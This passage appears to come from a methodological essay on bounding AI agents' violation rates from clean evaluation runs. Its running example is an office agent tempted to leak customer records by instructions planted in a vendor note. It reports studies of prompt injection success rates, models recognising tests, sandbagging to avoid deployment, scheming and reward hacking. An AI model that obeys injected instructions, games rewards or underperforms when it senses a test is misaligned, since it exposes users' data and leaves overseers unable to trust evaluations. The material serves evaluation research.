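A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way, and a ratio near 0 means it is strong evidence for the acceptable model. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If the riskier model's rate is 0.1% and the acceptable model's is 0.05%, a clean result on all 520 gives a ratio of 0.77. Someone who began with even odds would still think the riskier model 44% likely.

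The same benchmark is much more informative about common harms. If the rates being compared are 1% and 0.5%, 138 clean prompts halve the odds of the higher rate and 458 cut them by a factor of ten, so AdvBench is large enough for both. Halving both rates roughly doubles the number of prompts required, so the test becomes infeasible for very rare harms. Kaur takes 100,000 prompts as the feasible limit and again compares a riskier rate with half that rate. If the riskier rate is below about 1.4 harms per 100,000 prompts, even a clean result on all 100,000 would not halve the odds.

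That boundary rate falls by half if the acceptable model never causes harm, instead of causing it half as often. Requiring stronger evidence raises it. A regulator who considers a mistaken release a hundred times worse than a needless delay, and who starts from even odds that the model is unacceptable, should require those odds to fall by a factor of 100. By Kaur's calculation, this takes 915 clean prompts at a harm rate of 1% and 92,097 at 0.01%.

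Kaur also argues that, for common harms, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single observed harm, and that it is 1.4 times as strong, measured in bits, for 520 prompts and a rate of 1%. The riskier model would produce about five harmful replies on average and the acceptable one two or three, so a single harmful reply also points towards the acceptable model.

Evaluators can get more evidence from each trial by using a better attack. Kaur replaces $p_u$ and $p_s$ in the formula with $q_1$, the chance that a procedure elicits harm from a risky model, and $q_0$, the chance that it does so from an acceptable one. Suppose a team of skilled attackers would succeed against 90% of risky models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the team fails, the odds that the model is risky fall by a factor of nine. A fixed benchmark that elicits harm on 0.1% of prompts from a risky model and 0.05% from an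 acceptable one would need about 4,400 prompts, all without harm, to lower the odds as much.

A team that succeeds against 90% of risky models and 85% of acceptable ones has the same success rate against risky models, but its failures say much less. Five failed campaigns in a row lower the odds by a factor of only 7.6. If it succeeds equally often against both, its failure carries no evidence at all. A high attack success rate is therefore a poor guide to how much a zero proves, because the evidence comes from the gap between the two rates. (The figures for these teams are illustrations, not measurements of real attacks.)

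Kaur recommends measuring $q_1$ with a positive control, a reference model known to have the dangerous ability. She says that laboratories often build such models but almost never report $q_1$. For the office agent, an undetected leak does not count as a success, so both rates must include the detection probability. If the harness detects nothing, $q_1$ and $q_0$ are both zero and the likelihood ratio is 1. A hundred messages from an attacker who adapts each one to the last reply count as one trial.

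### When the runs are not independent

The bounds so far treat 70 runs as 70 separate pieces of evidence. That may be reasonable for measuring how the agent responds to one particular note, but 70 runs with the same note are only one sample if the evaluators want to know about vendor notes in general.

Suppose they had instead used seven different notes, with ten runs each. An agent that resists a note once tends to resist it again, so the ten runs repeat some information. Survey statisticians measure this with the design effect, $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of runs per note and $\rho$ is the correlation between runs with the same note. With a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, and the 70 runs are equivalent to about 37 independent ones. With a correlation of 1, the 70 runs would be equivalent to seven, and the upper bound would rise from 4.2% to 35%.

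Kaur warns against putting the reduced number of runs straight into the exact formula, which was designed for whole numbers of independent trials. Doing so with 37 runs gives a bound of about 7.8%. A beta-binomial model, which lets each note have its own violation rate, gives 6.0% for the same correlation. Both figures depend on the correlation, which the evaluators can't estimate from the 70 clean runs because every result is the same. They would have to estimate it from runs of a more susceptible model, or report the bound for several plausible values.

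The choice of what to count can make a result look stronger than it is. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* could have divided its 20 components by operating condition, giving 0 of 54 and an upper bound of 5.4%. It reports this figure as a description but bases its verdict on the 20. Kaur discusses a published result for Anthropic's Claude 2, in which 4 of 328 prompts produced a reply judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. The researchers sampled five replies to each prompt, so the result is a rate per prompt. Users receive individual replies, but the rate per reply can't be calculated from the published figures.

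### When controls are easier to detect than real violations

The joint bound of 6.2% also depends on the harness detecting real leaks as often as it detects the controls. It won't if all 20 controls put the customer list in the body of an email and the scorer cannot read attachments.

If half of the agent's leaks would be spreadsheets, the lowest plausible detection probability is half of 83%, and the bound rises from 6.2% to 12.3%. If all of its leaks would be spreadsheets, there is no bound. If the scorer handles some forms of leak differently, the evaluators should calculate a detection rate for each form.

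In controls that use the real agent, a miss may be a refusal rather than a detection failure. If the harness reports 19 of 20, counting the miss as a detection failure gives a conservative bound of 6.8%.

### Correcting for false alarms

A harness can also report a leak that never happened. If $f$ is the chance of a false alarm in a run without a leak, the probability that a run is flagged is

$$sp + f(1-p).$$

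Evaluators can ignore the false-alarm rate $f$ when the count is zero. False alarms would only have made a zero less likely, so a bound calculated without them is, if anything, too high. But a zero can be suspicious if false alarms are common. A scorer that wrongly flags 4% of harmless runs has only a 5.7% chance of flagging none of 70 runs, even if the agent is faultless. When a zero is this unlikely, the evaluators should check whether the scorer received the real runs in the same form as the controls.

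A nonzero count does need correcting. Rearranging the expression above gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, where $r$ is the share of runs flagged:

$$p = \frac{r-f}{s-f}.$$

Suppose the scorer flags 3 of the 70 runs, or 4.3%. If it detects 90% of real leaks and wrongly flags 4% of harmless runs, the corrected violation rate is 0.3%. False alarms alone would produce nearly all of the flags.

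The accuracy of the correction depends on the accuracy of the estimates of $s$ and $f$. An example used to illustrate *bootComb*, a software package for combining uncertain estimates, comes from a study of health workers in Malawi. Of 500 participants, 84 (16.8%) tested positive for coronavirus antibodies. The test had detected 238 of 270 known positive samples and had given false alarms on 6 of 88 known negative ones. With these figures, the corrected rate is about 12.3%. But six false alarms in 88 samples are compatible with a false-alarm rate from 2.5% to 14.3%, and over that range the corrected rate falls from about 17% to about 3%.

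Negative controls matter most when the true rate is low. In simulations for *Standardization of enzyme-linked immunosorbent assays for serosurveys of the SARS-CoV-2 pandemic*, increasing the number of negative controls from 100 to 300 and then 1,000 narrowed the uncertainty, especially when almost nobody had been infected. The office evaluators have the same reason to run more negative controls if they expect few leaks.

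Rare events also make individual alarms hard to interpret. *The First Positive* considers a condition that affects one person in 250,000. If the test wrongly flags one healthy person in 13,000, only 4.9% of positive results are correct, compared with 100% if it never flags a healthy person.

Using the upper bound as a cautious estimate of the violation rate can therefore mislead evaluators. Suppose the company installs a monitor that catches 90% of leaks and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of harmless runs. At a leak rate of 4.2%, about 98% of its alarms would be real. If the agent leaks only once in 10,000 runs, about 8% would be real. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues more generally that an upper bound chosen to be conservative can backfire in later calculations. It recommends using all available information about the likely rate and carrying the whole range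 of uncertainty into those calculations.

### Scores given by language models

When a language model acts as the scorer, researchers can estimate $s$ and $f$ by comparing its verdicts with human labels. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the Rogan–Gladen formula to such judges. Their confidence interval accounts for uncertainty from both the test and the human labels. In simulations with a judge that accepted 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, the usual interval almost never contained the true accuracy, while the corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time.

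Their method adds one success and one failure to each set of controls, which is slightly more cautious than using the raw counts. For the office agent, with 20 of 20 positive controls detected and no false alarms in 50 negative controls, it gives an interval from 0% to 6.0%. The upper limit is close to the 6.2% from splitting the error.

Correcting a judge is not always worth the effort. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies, Lee and colleagues found that none of the seven judges they examined would improve on the human labels alone. A judge helps most when it is accurate and can score far more cases than people can.

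Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, address the slightly different question of whether a model's failure rate is below a chosen limit. They convert the limit into the share of runs that an imperfect judge would flag. With $s$ at 90% and $f$ at 4%, for example, a limit of 5% real violations becomes a limit of 8.3% flagged runs. They then lower the limit to allow for uncertainty in the judge's error rates, so a team with few human labels finds it harder to certify a model.

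This allowance fails when the judge detects every control. The part that covers uncertainty in $s$ is proportional to $\hat{s}(1-\hat{s})$, where $\hat{s}$ is the share of controls detected. When $\hat{s} = 1$, this part is zero, so detecting 1 of 1 controls counts as much as detecting 20 of 20. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their approximation may be unreliable for very small sets of labels or rare failures, and suggest Clopper–Pearson bounds for those cases.

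All of these corrections assume that the judge errs at the same rate on the labelled cases as on the real ones. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) shows how this assumption can fail when researchers compare two conditions. Six models answered questions about invented cities, films and scientists, then received follow-up messages, some asking them to reconsider and others insisting that the thing existed. An automatic scorer, which passed difficult cases to a language model, decided whether each reply made an unsupported claim.

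The scorer had an overall F1 score of 0.916, where 1 is perfect, but its false-alarm rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% between conditions. These rates come from small samples, and a statistical test could not rule out that they were all equal. A larger comparison on matched cases gave clearer evidence of a problem. The scorer measured a 9.3 percentage point increase in the rate of unsupported claims when a message expressed confidence in the model's knowledge, compared with a neutral message. A separate language model, used as the reference, measured an increase of 2.3 points, which could have been chance.

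Crayton also tried to correct another comparison using error rates measured separately for each condition. The corrected difference was 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7, which is too wide to be useful. Labelling the matched cases directly worked better. A model, not people, produced the reference labels, so they may contain errors too.

For the office agent, this matters if the evaluators compare its behaviour with and without a warning about vendor papers. A warned agent might mention the outside address more often when explaining why it will not send anything there, and a language-model judge might mistake some of those explanations for leaks. The evaluators should run positive and negative controls in both conditions and calculate the error rates separately for each.

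## What working controls leave open

Suppose the office evaluators have done all of this well. The harness detected 20 of 20 positive controls, the agent read the vendor's note in 70 runs without leaking anything, and the upper bound on its violation rate is 6.2%. Someone could accept these figures and still doubt that the company should give the agent access to its customer database.

### Obvious leaks and disguised ones

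All 20 controls sent the customer list in plain text, so they provide no evidence that the harness would detect an agent that mentions one customer's details in a friendly question about a delivery.

Evaluators can answer this objection with a graded series of controls. They produce the same violation in several forms, from blatant to subtle, and report how often the harness detects each one. Together these rates make a detection curve. Here is an invented example for the office, with 20 controls per form:

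| Form of the leak | Controls detected | Lowest plausible detection probability | Upper bound on the rate of such leaks after 70 clean runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer list in the message body | 20 | 83% | 6.2% |
| Customer list as a spreadsheet | 20 | 83% | 6.2% |
| Three records retyped as a sentence | 14 | 46% | 11.2% |
| One customer's details in a delivery question | 6 | 12% | 43% |
| A customer described but not named | 0 | 0% | None |

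The 95% confidence level applies to each row's bound separately, not to all five together. The evaluators can claim that the agent seldom sends out whole customer lists, but they can't claim anything about how often it describes customers without naming them. The average detection rate of 60% would be a poor summary because nobody knows which forms this agent would use.

Published agent evaluations seldom seem to include such a curve. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did something similar for frequency in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Before testing a new OpenAI model, they stated that an unknown kind of misbehaviour would have to occur in about three in 100,000 conversations for their audit to detect it. They also report that the audit would have found calculator hacking, their name for a known way in which an earlier model gamed its reward.

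A detection curve covers only the forms of leak that someone thought of, and the people who wrote the scorer tend to think of leaks it can catch. Similarly, the repaired gates in *Bounded Loops* let through many items with a new kind of damage. The office evaluators should therefore ask someone who has not read the scorer's code to write the subtle controls.

Evaluators can also test an agent under different levels of pressure. Apollo Research's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* describes tests of whether models covertly pursue a goal in three settings. In one, the model is told to pursue its goal very strongly and that nothing else matters. Finding no violations under such pressure is stronger evidence of restraint than finding none without it, but a violation under that pressure is weak evidence about ordinary use. Apollo Research finds it hard to draw clear real-world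 recommendations from the results.

### Resistance on one channel

An agent that ignores instructions in a vendor's note may still obey the same instructions in a message from its user. *ANGLER* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found large differences depending on where malicious instructions appeared. It tested eight models on ordinary jobs on nine simulated websites, with each job combined with a malicious goal, such as sending an unauthorised message. Direct injection added the malicious instruction to the user's own request. The other four kinds of attack put it on a web page, as ordinary text, a pop-up, a warning banner or an advertisement.

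Each page attack began with a button or link, so the researchers could count both how often the agent clicked it and how often the attack succeeded. A program confirmed that the malicious goal was not met at the start, then checked the state of the website to determine whether the attack had succeeded. The ranges below cover the four kinds of page attack.

| Model | Success of direct injection | Success of page attacks | Clicks on the planted button or link |
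|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 29.3% to 42.3% | 46.3% to 89.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22.5% | 8.3% to 24.5% | 29.4% to 80.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32.5% | 0.0% to 0.5% | 0.0% to 5.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 39.8% | 0.0% to 2.3% | 0.0% to 2.3% |

(For direct injection on Claude Sonnet 5.5, the paper's text gives 32.9% instead of the 39.8% in its table.)

Testing only page attacks would make Claude Sonnet 5.5 look much safer than Sonnet 4.5, but testing only direct injection would suggest the opposite. Averaging across attack types also hides such differences. Attacks on GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded 9.7% of the time overall, but that figure doesn't show that the model was nearly immune to page attacks or how it responded to direct injection.

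Direct injection also works as a positive control here. It shows that both newer models can carry out malicious goals on these websites and that the harness records the result, so inability does not explain their low rates under page attacks. But it doesn't show that they saw the planted content, because the published figures only measure clicks.

The models that obeyed may be excusable, because the attacker's words were part of the user's message and the agent had no obvious way to know that the user had not written them. The two routes therefore differ in apparent authority as well as location, which is another reason not to assume that a result for one holds for the other.

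The office evaluators should limit their claim to instructions in vendor files. If the agent also reads incoming emails and calendar invitations, each source needs its own attack runs, positive control and reported count.

### Recognising the test

A positive control can pass even if the tested agent knows that it is in a test, because a scripted agent does the same thing wherever it runs, and a model with permission to send the records has little reason to refuse even if it suspects a test. In the real runs, though, the agent might notice that the vendor and the employee are invented, and behave better than it would in deployment. The harness would then correctly record no leaks, but the agent might still leak records once deployed.

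An agent's recognition of the test weakens the bound in the same way as missed detections. Suppose the agent recognises the test in 60% of runs and never leaks in those. Even with a perfect harness, 70 clean runs then give an upper bound of 4.2% divided by 0.4, or about 10.5%, on its leak rate when it doesn't recognise the test. If it always recognises the test, the runs give no bound on that rate. A positive control can measure how often the harness detects leaks, but not how often the agent recognises the test.

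There is good evidence that models can recognise tests. In 2025, Apollo Research saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason about being evaluated in up to a third of runs in its scheming tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to classify 746 transcripts, some from evaluations and others from real use. The models' AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. AUROC is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best.

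These scores show what models can do when asked, but not whether they consider the question during a task. Relying on what they volunteer is risky. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found that a simple measure of the internal activations of six open models separated test prompts from real conversations, with an AUROC above 0.7 at each model's best layer. Yet a judge found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's replies to test prompts. The internal measure also barely predicted which replies would mention a test.

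It is less clear whether models behave differently when they recognise an evaluation. *Value Leakage* (2026) added a sentence telling models that the task was an evaluation of their behaviour. This greatly reduced the measured bias, although the sentence may have worked partly as a warning to be careful. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites weaker effects from earlier work, including a study in which only five of 25 models had a gap of more than 1% in how often they complied. The effect probably depends on the model and the task, so evaluators can't assume that it is absent from their own evaluations.

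Evaluators can make a test harder to recognise by building it from real work. Williams and colleagues took users' conversations with one model, removed everything after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. The new model mentioned being tested about as often as models do in production, and much less often than in traditional evaluations. Tools are harder to simulate. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 conversations for GPT-5.4, but the rate after release was 35.2. They attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulated environment and the real one.

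The office evaluators could build their test from the company's old vendor files and add only the note. They could then ask the model to distinguish transcripts of the test from transcripts of ordinary office work. Li and colleagues recommend that the same family of models produce both sets, because the model that wrote a transcript affects how test-like it appears.

Another check is to compare how often the agent mentions being tested in the evaluation and in real use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the model's developer, makes this comparison and reports normal rates everywhere except in an evaluation that uses jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. A higher rate in the evaluation is a warning, but equal rates don't rule out that the model recognised the test, since it can do so without mentioning it. When a model mentions testing very often, evaluators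 may have to withhold a verdict. According to Heidari and colleagues, one outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment for this reason.

### Underperforming on purpose

An agent that recognises a test of its abilities may also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Even in the office test, an agent could sandbag the capability probe. The evaluators would then record its safety result as "not measurable", which would help the agent only if someone mistook this for a pass.

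*Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (Dyer, Jarne Ornia et al., 2025) studies whether scores alone can expose sandbagging. At each step of a 50-step test, a simulated agent chooses one of five actions and receives a score from 0 to 90 for how dangerous the result is. The agent aims for high scores, but the evaluators withdraw it if its total reaches a safety threshold. If the total stays below the threshold, they release the agent to act freely for a further period. Its best strategy is often to choose harmless actions during the test and dangerous ones afterwards.

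Dyer and colleagues compared this strategist with an incompetent agent that always chooses the least dangerous action. For each sequence of scores, they calculated how likely each agent was to produce it and used the ratio to judge which one had. With a lenient threshold of 500 points, the method separated the two almost perfectly. With a strict threshold of 100, it became almost useless if the strategist expected 100 free steps after release. One extremely dangerous answer would have used up 90 of the 100 points, so the strategist had to act almost exactly like the incompetent agent.

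The office test is even stricter, because a single leak counts against the agent. A strategic agent and an obedient one would both avoid leaking. If neither ever leaks, no statistical test on the leak counts can distinguish them, however many runs there are.

Dyer and colleagues suggest keeping the agent unaware of how strict the test is and how much freedom it might have afterwards. Their detection method would be easier to defeat in practice than in the simulation, because it assumes a known strategy and a real agent could vary its failures to look incompetent. For agents whose weights are available, they cite earlier work in which adding random noise to the weights improved the scores of sandbagging models.

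### What held the agent back

Even an agent that does not suspect a test can have a clean record without having followed the policy. It may have skimmed over the instruction in the note, or it may have had no reason to send the records because doing so would not have helped with the employee's summary. In the second case, the agent might still send the records later if a vendor explains convincingly why it needs them.

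To investigate why a count was zero, evaluators can run comparisons that each change one possible reason. Since the count can't go any lower, each comparison should remove something that may have held the agent back.

| Change to the task | What new leaks would suggest |
|---|---|
| Delete the rule against sending records outside | The rule was restraining the agent |
| Explain in the note that the vendor needs the records to fix failed deliveries | The agent had lacked a reason |
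| Move the instruction to the top of the order list | The agent had overlooked it |

In a 2026 post on designing environments to understand models' motives, Gerson Kroiz and Aditya Singh describe how easily a test can suggest the wrong motive. They told DeepSeek R1 that it was being evaluated for deployment and gave it arithmetic questions. A file said that a model scoring above 50% would not be deployed and would have its knowledge of arithmetic removed. R1 could score near 100%, but it scored 50% or less in 59.3% of runs, which looked like self-protection.

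R1's reasoning suggested another explanation. The prompt began with a statement that the evaluators wanted to find out whether they could deploy the model, and R1 often concluded that the evaluators wanted a low score. Kroiz and Singh tried two sets of changes to clarify the users' intentions without telling R1 to do its best. The rate of low scores fell to 6.5% with one set and 4.2% with the other. For OpenAI's o3, the changes reduced the rate from 31.6% to as low as 0%.

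The post concluded that confusion fully explained the behaviour of both models. Bronson Schoen disputed this for o3 in the comments on a companion post, *Why did my model do that*. He had worked on *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a 2025 study by Apollo Research and OpenAI that used a similar test. In that study, o3 also scored low under some prompts that did not mention a deployment decision, but not when the stated consequences were unrelated to its own fate. Schoen argued that researchers can almost always find some change that makes a bad behaviour disappear. Kroiz and Singh's side replied that their changes were aimed only at confusion, but withdrew the strong wording and called their evidence on o3 "far from conclusive".

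Schoen's objection applies to the office contrasts too. If moving the instruction produces leaks, the agent may have overlooked it before, but the new position may also have made it look like part of the employee's order. The evaluators need a second contrast that makes the instruction more noticeable in a different way, such as by giving its file a clearer name. If both changes produce leaks, the more likely explanation is that the agent had overlooked the instruction.

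One reason for a behaviour can also hide the effect of another. In an experiment from the companion post, Kimi K2.5 edited an email that asked investors for money, and found a legal file showing that a client used the company's product for surveillance. It added a warning in 65% of runs, and in none when the file held ordinary content. Moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden lowered the rate only to 59%. After the researchers removed several other reasons to warn the investors, including signs that the email was misleading, the same move lowered the rate from 19% to 3%. If each of the three office contrasts produces no leaks, the evaluators should combine them before concluding that none of these factors matters.

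### Adjusting a scenario until something happens

Researchers sometimes revise a scenario until the agent misbehaves. Kroiz and Singh describe this as one way to build an environment, because they need bad behaviour to investigate and current models rarely misbehave unless the scenario is somewhat contrived. This is a reasonable way to find an example, but the share of runs with violations in the final version is a biased estimate of how often the agent misbehaves.

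Chance alone can produce a large bias. Suppose an agent leaks in 10% of runs whatever the scenario, and researchers try 20 versions with ten runs each. The chance that at least one version will show three or more leaks is about 77%. If they keep that version and publish its result, they will report a rate of at least 30%.

New runs of the chosen version would bring the figure back to about 10%. They would not help if that version provokes more leaks than the others, because its rate would then be correct for that scenario but too high for ordinary work. The agent may even be acting out what it thinks the user expects, a possibility that *extending performative misalignment* (David, Rustem and Taywon) discusses for models that seem to scheme. Each revision that makes the temptation plainer may also make it easier for the agent to tell what behaviour is expected.

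ANGLER shows how much feedback can raise an attack success rate. Its attacker uses the results of earlier runs to choose and rewrite later attacks, which succeeded in 20.36% of runs, compared with 15.24% for attacks chosen at random. This adaptive search is useful for finding weaknesses, but neither figure estimates how often real websites would compromise an agent. Results from such a search also need repeating. For Qwen3-VL, the main comparison gives 14.6% with the adaptive attacker and 11.6% without it. In three complete repetitions, the adaptive attacker scored 14.6%, 12.1% and 11.0%, so the main comparison used the highest score.

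Evaluators can also bias the leak rate towards zero if they revise the office task whenever the agent leaks and stop when it has a clean record. They can avoid both biases by tuning the scenario on controls and then freezing it. In the office task, they can adjust the vendor's note until a scripted agent's leaks register every time and a susceptible model nearly always obeys. They then freeze the note, the scorer, the number of runs and the rules for excluding runs before the tested agent sees anything. If they later find a real fault, they can repair it, but they should report both versions and start the count again.

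Williams and colleagues came close to this. They registered their hypotheses, fixed the instructions to their automatic graders, and froze their predictions for GPT-5.4 before looking at the production results, although the predictions used a method they had changed after the model's release. One hypothesis was that their forecasts would be more accurate than assuming that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as before. The results did not support it, and because it was on record, the researchers could not quietly replace it with one that fit the results better.

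An attack tuned on a weak model and then frozen may be too crude to work on a stronger one. A success rate of zero would then be weak evidence that the stronger model resists other attacks. Evaluators can reduce this risk by tuning the attack on several susceptible models. They can also search separately for attacks that work on the tested agent, and report any successes as examples rather than as a rate.

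### How many controls are worth their cost

Controls use time that evaluators could spend on more test runs. In ANGLER, the average run took 64 seconds with the fastest model and 300 seconds with the slowest. At 300 seconds each, 70 office runs would take nearly six hours, and 20 controls with the same agent would add 100 minutes. Scripted controls are much faster because they don't wait for a model. Writing controls and finding out why they failed probably takes more time than running them.

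The first scripted control is almost always worth running. If there is a 10% chance that the harness is completely broken, a one-minute control has a 10% chance of preventing six hours of useless runs. This saves about 35 minutes on average, before counting the harm that a false zero could do.

A small set of controls is enough when the evaluators need only a rough answer. Five successful controls and 70 clean runs give an upper bound of 10.7%, which may be enough to decide whether to continue with a prototype that handles invented data. After a small change to a harness that has already passed a full set, one scripted control per channel will reveal a complete failure. One confirmed leak is enough to show that an agent can leak records, even without a positive control, though the evaluators should still rule out a false alarm.

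A small set of controls is not enough if the evaluators want to claim that violations are rare, if the scorer's verdicts vary, or if the leaks differ greatly in form. Testing five forms of leak on three channels, with 20 controls for each combination, would take 300 controls. The evaluators can instead give 100 prepared runs, 20 of each form, directly to the scorer and send 20 plain leaks through each channel, so that only 60 controls have to pass through the whole harness. This assumes that the channel carrying the instruction does not affect how the scorer judges a leak, so they should also send a few of the subtle leaks through the whole harness.
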